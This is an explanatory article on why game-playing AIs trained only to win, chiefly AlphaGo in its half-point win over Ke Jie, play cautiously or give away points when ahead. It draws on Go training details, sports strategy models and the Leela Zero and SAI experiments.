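# Cautious play by game-playing AIs that maximize the chance of winning

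## Win probability, margin and how a Go program picks its moves

DeepMind, a London AI company, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. On 23 May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo played the first of three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old professional whom DeepMind's press release for the game, *Day 1* (2017), described as the world's number one. AlphaGo won by half a point, which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, called "the closest margin possible" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*).

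The closeness is puzzling because other evidence suggests that AlphaGo was much the stronger player. AlphaGo Master, the version that played at Wuzhen, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals earlier that year. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rated Master more than 1,100 points above the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. Okun, who covered the Wuzhen event for the American Go Association, heard David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, put the difference between the two versions at three handicap stones, which are free moves given to the weaker side at the start. Silver warned that a handicap between two programs might not apply to human opponents.

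The people following the first game did not think it was close either. *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (Garlock, 2017) reported that Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, thought AlphaGo was leading from fairly early on. In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, Uberdude wrote that AlphaGo had been further ahead than the final score showed and had played a soft, safe endgame. Another forum member reported that DeepZenGo, a separate Go program, estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at more than 80% in the middle of the game and close to 100% in the endgame. A forum member's reading of a video stream is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with Redmond's analysis. Ke Jie then resigned the other two games.

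At the press conference after the first game, Hassabis said that AlphaGo tries to maximize its probability of winning, not the size of the win, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). To judge how much this explains, it helps to know how Go players count a game and how AlphaGo chooses a move.

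### Scoring and komi

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, which DeepMind used for its matches, each player then gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy and every empty intersection they enclose.

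Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. In Wuzhen komi was 7.5 points, and AlphaGo started the game with those points because Ke Jie had Black. The half point rules out a tie.

If every intersection ends up belonging to one side or the other, a half-point win for White means that Black has 184 intersections and White has 177, plus 7.5 points of komi, which gives White 184.5. If Ke Jie had taken one more intersection from White, he would have won by 185 to 183.5.

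The margin is the difference between the two final scores, and the result is who scored more. Only the result counts in a professional match, so a win by half a point is as good as a win by thirty. The margin is often unknown because the losing side resigns first. All five of Lee Sedol's games against AlphaGo ended that way, as VentureBeat pointed out, and so did nine of the ten games that the European champion Fan Hui played against it in October 2015. AlphaGo won the tenth by 2.5 points. Of the 18 games in the matches against Fan, Lee and Ke, only two had counted margins. Both were small, but two games are too few to show a habit. AlphaGo's reputation for conservative play also rests on other evidence, including Redmond's remarks on the online games in the American Go Association's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017).

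### From a position to a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, gives the fullest description of how AlphaGo works, covering the version that beat Fan Hui. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. AlphaGo therefore uses two neural networks, one to limit how many moves it considers and the other to limit how far ahead it has to look.

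The policy network takes in a board position and assigns a probability to each legal move. DeepMind trained it to predict the human's next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen in training. During play, the program first considers the moves to which the network gives a high probability.

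The value network takes in a position and puts out a single number $v$ between −1 and +1, where +1 stands for a certain win for the player to move and −1 for a certain loss. If $p$ is the win probability, then

$$v = p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

so a value of 0 means even chances and a value of 0.8 means 90%. AlphaGo resigned when its best move had a value below −0.8, which is to say when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

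It may seem odd to speak of probability at all here. Go has no dice and no hidden cards, and with a komi of 7.5 every position is already won for one side if both play perfectly. The perfect value function would only ever return +1 or −1. What the value network estimates is something else, the average outcome of games that continue from the position when both sides choose their moves by a given policy $\pi$ (a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to moves):

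$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both sides play by } \pi\,],$$

where $s$ is the position and $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win probability of 90% therefore means that a strong but fallible player, facing a copy of itself, would be expected to win nine times in ten from there. It is not a forecast about Ke Jie in particular. DeepMind's engineers could read the number off during a game, and in its account of the second game in Wuzhen DeepMind quoted Silver as saying that for much of that day it had stood level.

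AlphaGo combines the two networks in Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that samples many possible continuations and averages how good they look. Each sample, or simulation, starts from the current position and moves forward through the moves already explored, taking the one with the highest $Q + u$ at each step. The first term, $Q$, is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move. The second, $u$, is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave the move and $N$ is the number of simulations that have already gone through it. The bonus steers early simulations towards moves that a human expert would consider, and it shrinks as $N$ grows, so later choices depend mainly on $Q$.

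When the walk reaches a position at the edge of the explored tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. It asks the value network for $v$, and it also plays the game out to the end with a fast and much cruder policy (a rollout) and notes who won. It gives the two numbers equal weight:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z.$$

Then the program goes back along the path and updates the average $Q$ of every move on it. If four simulations have passed through a move and returned 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the move's $Q$ is 0.75, which corresponds to a win probability of 87.5%.

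When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average. The visit count is less sensitive to outliers, since a move that only a few simulations have tried can have a high average by luck. The two criteria usually agree, because the search runs more simulations on moves with high averages. When they disagreed, the version DeepMind used in matches kept searching.

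### What the training rewards

The evaluation of positions here comes mostly from the value network, so explaining the half-point game requires knowing what DeepMind trained that network to predict. The training relied on self-play, in which the program plays games against itself. DeepMind took a copy of the policy network that had learned from human games and had it play earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero for every move until the end of the game, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. After each batch of games, the training algorithm made the winning side's moves slightly more probable and the losing side's moves slightly less probable. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated humans.

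Silver and colleagues then had this stronger network play some 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. They trained the value network on these positions to minimize the squared error $(z - v)^2$. They used only one position per game because a network trained on whole games from the human database had memorized how particular games ended. Its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games (0.37 against 0.19).

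In all of this the margin turns up for an instant and then disappears. To find out who won a finished game the software has to score it, and so at that moment it has the margin, call it $m$. But all it passes on is the sign:

$$z = +1 \ \text{if}\ m > 0, \qquad z = -1 \ \text{if}\ m < 0.$$

A win by half a point and a win by thirty produce the same $z$, the same error and the same adjustment to the network. Rollouts during a real game are scored the same way, so a crushing win raises a move's average exactly as much as a narrow one. The networks' inputs describe such things as the colour of each stone and the number of empty points next to each group, but they don't include a running score.

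Komi matters only because it sets the line between winning and losing, and the value network was trained only for a komi of 7.5. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo in handicap games, it kept komi at 7.5 and gave the opponent extra stones, because the network had not been trained for the usual handicap rules. AlphaGo also did not use dynamic komi, a technique from earlier Go programs that changes the komi during the search.

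Master, the version that Ke Jie faced, had a simpler design. In the later paper Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any human games, and they state that Master used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search. A single network now gives both the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the value $v$. In every position of a self-play game the search produces its own, better move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ from its visit counts, and training minimizes

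$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The score is in none of them. Master differed from Zero in keeping rollouts and some hand-built input features, and in starting out from human games. (On this last point Okun understood Silver differently and reported that Master had trained entirely on the games of its predecessors. The reward is the same either way.)

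The mathematics would have allowed DeepMind to reward the margin of victory instead of using +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its general description of the problem allows any number at the end of the game, as long as one side's gain is the other side's loss. NeuroGo, a program from the 1990s, learned to predict territory from self-play, while a later program, RLGO, learned to predict the winner. Both reached only a weak amateur level, so their results are weak evidence about which target is better. The choice of +1 and −1 does match tournaments, which reward winning regardless of the margin.

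This explains much of what is puzzling about the half-point game. AlphaGo has no reason to prevent a ten-point lead from shrinking to half a point if its estimated chance of winning stays the same, so the final margin is poor evidence of how close Ke Jie came to winning. It remains unclear why the lead shrank. AlphaGo may have given up points to make the win safer, as Hassabis implied in his remark about risk, or it may have lost them because its objective didn't reward keeping them.

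### Rewards in other games

Unlike Go, chess has no final score and so no margin of victory. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, worth 1, ½ and 0 points in a tournament, and an extra queen at checkmate adds nothing. But a chess player can settle for a draw, which isn't possible in Go with a fractional komi.

At the other extreme, the margin is the payoff in a cash game of poker. The chips stand for money, players can leave with theirs at any time, and winning 200 chips is worth twice as much as winning 100. A program that maximizes its expected chips therefore counts a large win as worth more than a small one.

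An objective like AlphaGo's raises two questions. The first is whether a program that is ahead gives up points to reduce its risk of losing, or is merely indifferent to points that cannot change the result. The second is whether such caution is a milder form of optimization, in which an agent pursues its goal to an adequate level and then stops, or whether the program is still optimizing as hard as it can for a goal in which no outcome ranks above a certain win.

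## Why a win-or-lose goal makes a player cautious when ahead and bold when behind

A bigger lead helps even a player who cares only about winning, because a ten-point lead survives more mistakes than a two-point lead. But the lead a player needs depends on how much can still go wrong, so a player who is ahead can improve the chance of winning either by increasing the lead or by making the rest of the game more predictable.

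### Mean and spread

The games that AlphaGo's win probability averages over end with different margins. Let $m$ be the mean of the final margins and $s$ their standard deviation, which measures how far a typical result lies from the mean. (The variance is $s^2$.)

Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The final margin is then $M = m + sX$, where $X$ is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The player wins if $M > 0$, which happens exactly when $X > -m/s$. Since the bell curve is symmetric,

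$$P(\text{win}) = P(X > -m/s) = P(X < m/s) = \Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that $X$ falls below $x$. This function always rises with $x$, so the move with the best chance of winning is the one with the largest $m/s$. A player who wanted the largest expected margin would just compare $m$.

Skinner (2011) derived this rule for basketball and American football in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*. AlphaGo doesn't calculate $m$ or $s$, and the formula is only a simple model of what its win probability depends on.

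The invented numbers below are for a player choosing between a quiet move and a sharp one, first when ahead and then when behind. The quiet move might strengthen a group of stones that is already fairly safe, and the sharp one might start a fight inside the opponent's territory.

| Position | Move | Mean margin | Standard deviation | $m/s$ | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Quiet | +6 | 3 | 2.0 | 97.7% |
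| Ahead | Sharp | +12 | 10 | 1.2 | 88.5% |
| Behind | Quiet | −6 | 3 | −2.0 | 2.3% |
| Behind | Sharp | −12 | 10 | −1.2 | 11.5% |

To maximize its chance of winning, the player should choose the quiet move when ahead and the sharp move when behind. Each choice gives up six expected points but raises the chance of winning by about nine percentage points. A player who maximized the expected margin would do the opposite, starting a fight when comfortably ahead and settling for a small, nearly certain loss when behind.

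The formula also gives the number of points a player should trade for safety. Two moves have the same win probability if they have the same ratio $z = m/s$, so cutting the standard deviation by one point is worth up to $z$ points of expected margin. At $z = 2$ a player should give up as many as two points for it, and at $z = 0$ none. At $z = -2$ the player should give up as many as two points to *increase* the standard deviation by one. The bigger the lead, the more points a player should trade for safety, but the resulting gain in win probability shrinks very quickly. Going from $z = 2$ to $z = 3$ adds 2.1 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 adds about 0.003.

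*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) gives an example in which caution does not lower the expected score. A player has ten shots in a contest against a friend and can take them all from the free-throw line, for two points each, or all from the three-point line. The player makes 60% of free throws and 40% of three-pointers, so the expected total is 12 points either way. The standard deviation is 3.1 points for the free throws and 4.65 for the three-pointers. The free throws are better if the friend will probably score 8, and the three-pointers are better if the friend will probably score 15.

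The safer option usually lowers a player's expected margin. Skinner finds that a favoured basketball team can raise its chance of winning by fouling on purpose, even when the resulting free throws increase the opponent's expected points. Free throws are worth one point each, so they produce a narrower range of totals. He reasons that a team with the lead should concede one point rather than give the other side a 50% chance at two.

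A win-maximizing player is cautious because of its position, not its temperament, and it becomes bold when it falls behind. Someone who dislikes risk itself, as most people do when their savings are at stake, would choose the quiet move whether ahead or behind. People do not reliably maximize their chance of winning. Skinner and Goldman describe a study of professional basketball players who took more risks when their team was behind, which is correct, but also when it had a large lead. A coach may also have other concerns. Skinner points out that the strategy with the best chance of an upset can also make a humiliating defeat more likely, and the coach could lose his job over it.

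### Two rounds to go

In the table, each move settles the game, but a player usually has more decisions to make afterwards. The standard way to handle this is backward induction, which finds the best choice in the last round for every possible score and then uses those answers to find the best choice in the round before.

For example, a player might lead by 1 with two rounds left. In each round the player can stand still, which keeps the lead the same, or bet, which adds 1 to the lead with probability 0.55 and subtracts 1 otherwise. A tie does not count as a win. Each bet adds 0.1 to the lead on average, so a player trying to maximize the expected margin would bet twice and expect to finish 1.2 points ahead.

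The chances of winning from the last round are as follows.

| Lead before the last round | Stand still | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 55% |
| 0 | 0% | 55% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |

Now go back one round. If the player stands still, the lead stays at 1, and standing still again wins for certain. If the player bets, there is a 55% chance of a lead of 2, from which a win is certain, and a 45% chance of a level score, from which the best choice wins 55% of the time. That comes to

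$$0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.7975.$$

Betting twice fails only if both bets lose, which has probability $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, so it wins 79.75% of the time. Declining both bets gives up 0.2 points of expected margin but avoids the 20.25% chance of failing to win.

In the first row of the table, however, the player leads by 2 with one round left, so it is certain to win whether it bets or stands still. A win-maximizer has no reason to prefer either choice. If it stands still, it gives up 0.1 expected points without improving its chance of winning.

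Now suppose the player is 1 behind and the bet succeeds with probability only 0.45. Each bet loses 0.1 points on average, so betting twice raises the expected final deficit from 1 to 1.2. But a player who doesn't bet never wins, while one who bets twice wins whenever both bets succeed, which happens 20.25% of the time. These are the same bets as before from the opponent's point of view, except that the player who is behind now decides whether to make them.

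If a level finish counted as half a win, the player who is 1 behind should bet only until the score is level and then stop, for an expected score of $0.45 \times 0.5 = 22.5\%$ of a win. A chess player is in a similar position, because they can often steer for a draw. *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, a robotics lecture by Atanasov, works through a two-game chess match in which the player can choose a timid style that mostly draws and never wins, or a bold style that either wins or loses. If the match is level after two games, it goes to sudden death. The best policy is to play timidly if and only if ahead.

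Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* analyzes a two-game match, with a tie-break if the score is level. Player A wins 45% of daring games and loses the rest, and draws 90% of conservative games and loses the rest. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so A expects 0.45 points from either kind of game and is the weaker player in both. If A plays daringly when level or behind and conservatively when ahead, A wins the match about 54% of the time. This advantage comes from switching styles, since A would win only 42.5% of the time by playing daringly throughout, and 36.5% by playing two conservative games followed by a daring tie-break.

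### Score and time left

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, treated such problems more generally. They wanted a team of soccer-playing robots to change tactics sensibly during a match. Earlier teams had used hand-written rules for this, such as playing aggressively when losing with less than a minute left. In the paper's setup, an agent collects rewards for a fixed number of steps, and in a game these add up to the difference in score. At the end, a threshold function turns the total into +1 if it is positive, 0 if it is zero, and −1 if it is negative. AlphaGo's training converts the result of a finished game in the same way, but without ties.

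One way to solve the problem is to add the score so far and the number of steps left to the description of each situation. Every reward before the end is then zero, and backward induction finds the best action for every combination of situation, score and time. In general, the best action depends on both the score and the time, and the resulting policy does not maximize the expected difference in score.

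Their example is a simplified soccer match with 120 steps and three tactics.

| Tactic | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that wanted the best expected score would play the balanced tactic throughout. With a win-or-lose goal, the best tactic in the last step depends on the score. A team leading by one goal ends up with a tie 5% of the time if it plays the balanced tactic, but only 2% if it plays the defensive one. A team trailing by one goal gets a tie 5% of the time with the balanced tactic and 25% with the offensive one. If the score is level, the balanced tactic is best. The defensive and offensive tactics are therefore each the right choice at certain scores, even though a team using either one concedes more goals than it scores on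 average.

A team that always plays balanced wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and ties the rest. The optimal policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%. It plays defensively with a large enough lead, offensively with a large enough deficit, and balanced in between. The lead or deficit needed to switch tactics shrinks as time runs out. A team that leads by more goals than there are steps left can't lose, so all three tactics have the same value and the solver picks balanced by default.

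McMillen and Veloso then generated 5,000 random games of the same form in which the team was always somewhat less likely to score than its opponent, whichever tactic it chose. With the policy that maximized the expected score difference, the team was on average 6.6 percentage points more likely to lose than to win. With the policy that maximized the result, it was 19.7 points more likely to win than to lose. That is a large effect for a weaker team, although the opponents in these games never changed their tactics in response.

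Most of the benefit of adjusting to the score comes late in the game. On a sample of 60 of these games, the optimal policy had an average value of 0.170 on a scale from −1 to +1. A policy that ignored the score for the first 40 of the 120 steps and then played optimally had a value of 0.161. One explanation comes from Skinner's formula. If each play improves the expected margin by a fixed amount, the total improvement grows in proportion to the number of plays left, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The mean therefore matters most when many plays are left, and a team should then score as efficiently as it can. The spread matters much more as the game nears its end.

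He also calculates when a team should switch to shooting only three-pointers if it makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, and its opponent makes 55% of its two-pointers. The switch cuts the team's expected score by 10% and increases the variance of its score by 90%. Under the rule of maximizing $m/s$, the team should switch when its deficit exceeds 0.39 times the number of possessions left, which is about eight points with 20 possessions to go. An exact calculation agrees closely with the rule when more than about ten possessions remain.

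Skinner and Goldman discuss a rule by the baseball statistician Bill James for when a lead in college basketball is safe. In its simplest form, the lead must be larger than the square root of the number of seconds left, so the threshold is 20 points with 400 seconds left and 10 points with 100. The rule follows from the same ratio $m/s$ if the lead is used as the mean and the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the time left.

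A Go program can work out the score and how much of the game is left from the board, because the stones determine who holds which territory and how much remains undecided. AlphaGo's value network could therefore learn to play differently in different positions even though its inputs do not include a running score. If Go resembles these simpler games, an objective that ignores the margin should make little difference in the opening and much more in the endgame when one player is clearly ahead, which is where commentators noticed AlphaGo's soft moves at Wuzhen.

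The mathematics of gambling has older, related results. According to *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*, Dubins and Savage proved that a gambler trying to reach a target sum at unfavourable odds does best by staking everything, or just enough to reach the target, and Ross proved that the smallest possible stakes are best when the odds are favourable.

### Where the normal model misleads

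The bell curve describes basketball well because a game consists of many possessions that have little influence on each other, and the sum of many such events is close to normally distributed. Moves in Go do influence each other. A single fight can decide whether a group of twenty stones lives or dies, and the possible margins then fall into two clusters with little between them.

The ratio of mean margin to standard deviation, $m/s$, can be a poor guide to the chance of winning. Compare three moves that all have a mean margin of +6 and a standard deviation of 3. The first has normally distributed results and wins 97.7% of the time. The second wins by 7 points with probability 0.9 and loses by 3 points with probability 0.1, so it wins 90% of the time. The third wins by 5 points with probability 0.9 and by 15 points with probability 0.1, so it never loses. A formula based only on $m/s$ gives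 all three the same win probability because it doesn't account for which side of the mean the unusual results are on.

Skinner found that the $m/s$ rule is also inaccurate about when to switch from shorter passes to the "Hail Mary", a long and desperate pass in American football. In his example, the pass gains 50 yards but works only 2% of the time. The rule relies on an approximation for large numbers of plays, which doesn't apply here because a team that resorts to a Hail Mary usually needs just one to succeed.

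The normal model can also be inaccurate when scores come in steps. If the friend in the shooting contest scores exactly 15, the model gives the free throws a 17% chance of winning and the three-pointers 26%, but an exact count gives each about 17%. The three-pointers' advantage is a 20% chance of making exactly five and tying, which the free throws can't do because 15 is odd. The value of that advantage depends on how a tie is scored, and under a fractional komi there are no ties.

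The other difficulty is that both players influence the spread $s$, and the one who is behind benefits from increasing it. If a player leads by an expected 6 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the opponent complicates the game until the standard deviation is 6, the leader's win probability falls from 97.7% to 84.1% even though the expected margin stays the same. A quiet move that leaves the opponent many ways to complicate the game may therefore be riskier than a sharp move that settles a fight immediately.

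Skinner and Goldman acknowledge that a team's best strategy depends on what the other team does, and suggest that in practice teams can judge this from an opponent's record. Some games can be solved for both sides together. *Play Like the Pros* (2020) does this for darts, with one player maximizing their probability of reaching zero first and the other minimizing that probability. The paper notes that a player's decision to aim for the bullseye depends partly on the opponent's score.

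The pattern seems to hold when both sides can choose how much risk to take. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe*, Cabral and Anderson analyse a contest in which the two players' choices jointly determine the variance of the lead but not its mean. They prove that there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. But the leader gets less benefit from playing safe, because the other player is raising the variance at the same time.

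AlphaGo's self-play training dealt with part of this problem, because the opponent was also trying to win and had the same reason to complicate a lost position. But that opponent was a version of AlphaGo, and a human professional who is behind may find complications that AlphaGo would not have tried against itself.

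## Two kinds of slack move in Go and chess programs

A slack move gives up expected margin without lowering the program's estimated win probability. Programs that play only to win make such moves for two different reasons, and the moves can look the same on the board.

A *protective* slack move gives up points because the quieter line is more likely to win. The program accepts a smaller average margin in return for less variation in the margin. An *indifferent* slack move gives up points without improving the chance of winning. The program is so far ahead that every reasonable move wins, and the estimated win probabilities are all so close to 1 that it cannot use them to rank the moves, a state called saturation. Its choice then depends on noise in the search and the biases of its policy network.

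Suppose White leads by eight points late in a game and reinforces a group of stones, giving up two points because a bigger move was open elsewhere. The move is protective if Black had a real chance of killing the group, and indifferent if the group was already safe.

### How the estimates saturate

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe a Go program that can play for a large margin as well as for the win. They model the win probability as an S-shaped curve,

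$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is the expected lead in points with komi included, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\beta = 1$, a single lost point has very different costs at different leads.

| Lead | Win probability | After losing one point | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 98.20% | 1.1 |
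| 8 | 99.97% | 99.91% | 0.06 |

A search can easily miss the difference in the last row. Suppose it runs 1,000 simulations through a move that keeps the eight-point lead and another 1,000 through a move that reduces it to seven, and each simulation returns a win or a loss. The better move would win more simulations only about half the time. Otherwise, the two would tie or the worse move would win more. AlphaGo's value network removes some of this randomness by returning a fraction instead of a win or loss, but its own errors are probably larger than a few hundredths of a percentage point.

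The policy network matters more in this situation than in a close game. If every move has the same average value $Q$, the moves differ only in the bonus $u$, and their visit counts are roughly proportional to the policy network's probabilities. After 1,000 simulations, a move with a probability of 0.5 has about 500 visits, and a move with 0.1 has about 100. AlphaGo plays the most-visited move, so it plays the one the policy network rated most probable before the search began.

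Training would not correct this tendency either. Master's network learned to match the visit counts of its own searches, so if it tended to lose a point in won positions, the searches would mostly reproduce that. Morandin and colleagues compare saturation to the "vanishing gradient" problem in neural networks, where a curve becomes so flat that a learning algorithm can't tell which direction leads to improvement.

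### AlphaGo's conservative reputation

Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui in October 2015, called the program's style conservative. Fan said "it seems like a wall". In the second game AlphaGo passed up a chance to capture some white stones in the lower left corner, and one analysis suggested that the move it chose was the safer way to win.

During the match against Lee Sedol the following March, one of AlphaGo's creators explained that if the program can win by 20 points with a probability of 80% or by 1½ points with a probability of 99%, it will choose the 1½ points. Hassabis made the same point in Wuzhen when he spoke of taking less risk. Both were describing protective slack, since the smaller win in the example is 19 percentage points more likely. Neither addressed positions where both moves win 99.9% of the time, although the same objective makes the program careless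 about points there.

Commentators on the Lee Sedol games had trouble deciding which kind of slack move they were seeing. The professional An Younggil called AlphaGo's move 80 in the first game slack. Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing Black's latent possibilities in that area to reduce the risk of losing. He wrote that he would love to know how AlphaGo had evaluated the move. After the second game, An suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better seen as "a declaration of victory" than as a mistake, a description that could fit either kind.

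All five games ended in resignation, so there are no final margins to compare, but DeepMind published some of AlphaGo's own win rates in commentaries by Fan Hui, which are more useful than how a move looks. Fan's *Challenge Match* covers the fifth game, in which AlphaGo had White. At move 58 AlphaGo shocked spectators with an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, but its win rate barely changed. The win rate had been 56% at move 26 and was only a little over 70% at move 68, so saturation can't explain the exchange. The dead stones helped a large white move at the bottom of the board work two moves later. Fan still thought that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game there, so the exchange was a trade, and possibly a poor one.

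Move 100 in the same game is a better candidate for protective slack. AlphaGo's win rate was 84% at move 90 and 86% at move 106. It played a solid jump instead of defending its territory in the centre, which Fan took as a sign that it was very optimistic about the result. It still had about a 15% chance of losing, so a safer move could have raised its chance of winning. But this reading is only plausible, because the commentary gives no win rate for the alternative.

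This game also came closest to ending with a counted margin. Lee was a few points behind when he resigned at move 280, just as Fan had begun to expect the players would have to count.

### Down to half a point

The clearest complaints about lost points concern Master, the version that beat Ke Jie. Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player* quotes Engadget's report that AlphaGo had built an early lead of 10 to 15 points in the game it won by half a point. If that count is right, the lead shrank by at least nine points. Giving up some of those points may have made the win safer in the middle of the game, but by the endgame DeepZenGo rated the win as nearly certain, so giving up more could hardly have made it safer.

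Michael Redmond says in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017) that Master, in its 60 online games, had "a disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and so won by the smallest possible margin. He found this less impressive than its ability to simplify complicated positions.

After the Ke Jie match, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and Redmond reviewed them in a series of videos. According to a forum commenter who followed the series, he often found the winning side carelessly losing points in these games too. A lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points with some 20 moves to go would shrink to 0.5 by the end. The commenter adds that these moves did not reduce the variance, so they did not improve the chance of winning, but they never turned a win into a loss. Redmond's explanation, which the commenter shares, was that AlphaGo's goal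 is to win and the win was already certain by then.

Indifferent slack should reduce a program's lead to the smallest winning margin and no further. As the last boundaries on the board settle, the S-shaped curve steepens into a step. If $\beta$ has risen to 20, a half-point lead already gives a 99.995% chance of winning, and a larger lead adds almost nothing. Under Chinese rules, a single intersection that passes from White to Black changes the margin by two points. If White is 2.5 points ahead, losing one intersection leaves it 0.5 ahead with almost the same win probability, but losing a second puts it 1.5 behind. At a half-point lead, the search can therefore tell the moves apart again, and the program stops giving up points.

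A program that gave up points for safety would have no reason to win by exactly half a point. Unless it gained something by giving up two spare points, it would do better to keep them in case it had misread the position.

The evidence for the self-play games is weaker than for Master's games against humans, because it rests on a viewer's summary. In his introduction to the series, Redmond lists Master's traits, including the endgame habit, and says that AlphaGo "has changed dramatically" since, but he doesn't say whether that habit changed. A half-point result is also weaker evidence of slack in these games, because slack requires a lead that shrank, and two copies of one program are evenly matched. Redmond describes the territory in the fourth game as very close throughout, with correct play leading to a half-point difference.

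### A blind test on a small board

Morandin and colleagues tried to measure how often a win-trained program plays such moves. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so they used Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows the published design of AlphaGo Zero. It won all 200 games it played as White against a weaker version of SAI on a 9 by 9 board. A strong version of SAI, adjusted to seek points, won 194 of 200 games as White against the same opponent.

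The researchers then drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled the 40 games and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, independently estimated the final score of each game and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

| | Leela Zero | Score-seeking SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin, in points | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Games with no suboptimal move | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

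Morandin and colleagues give $p = 0.013$ for the difference in the second row, which means that if the programs were equally clean, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about one in 75 such experiments. They used a chi-squared test, which is only approximate for small counts. Fisher's exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.03, so the result holds up, but the evidence is weaker. The evidence for the difference in margins is stronger ($p < 0.001$), and the two judges' estimates differed by only 1.5 points on average.

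The test has other limits. A 9 by 9 board has less than a quarter of the intersections of a full one, and its endgames are much shorter. The opponent was the weakest of the six networks the researchers had picked for their experiments, although they judged it stronger than a strong amateur. A player who is ahead can be more careless against such an opponent than against a professional. There were only two judges, and both were weaker players than the programs, so they may have marked down some good moves they did not understand.

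Leela Zero and SAI are also different networks with different training, so the goal may not explain the whole gap. But a comparison within SAI suggests the goal matters a great deal. When set to maximize only their chance of winning, SAI's strong networks, playing White, beat the same opponent by an average of 7.5 points, close to Leela Zero's 6.3.

The judges could not separate protective slack from indifferent slack, since a move that gives up two points for safety is also suboptimal in points. Indifference is the more likely explanation for most of the cases in this experiment, because Leela Zero won all 200 games and so had little risk to reduce.

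### Won endgames in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, but a chess program can waste moves as a Go program wastes points. If training rewards only the result, a won endgame has the same value whether checkmate takes 10 moves or 60. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play, became known for shuffling its pieces aimlessly in endgames that any club player could win. These moves are purely indifferent slack, because there is no risk left to reduce.

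To address this, the developers gave the network another output, the "moves left" head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The search turns this prediction into a small bonus, so when several moves have nearly the same value, the program now favors the one that wins sooner.

A small bonus of this kind, for speed or (in Go) for points, can also test whether a program's quiet moves are protective or indifferent. The program would keep playing protective moves, because they raise its chance of winning by enough to outweigh the bonus, but it should stop playing indifferent ones, which have no such advantage.

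Chess has a counterpart to the half-point limit. A player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a winning program can delay only so long before it risks a draw.

### Telling them apart in a game record

Game records list only the moves, but telling protective slack from indifferent slack requires the program's estimates. A slack move is protective if its estimated win probability is clearly higher than that of the move that would have kept the points, and indifferent if the two estimates are equal and both close to 1. DeepMind's commentaries give AlphaGo's win rate after some of the moves it played and seldom give one for a move it rejected, so a reader can rule out saturation but can't confirm that a slack move was safer.

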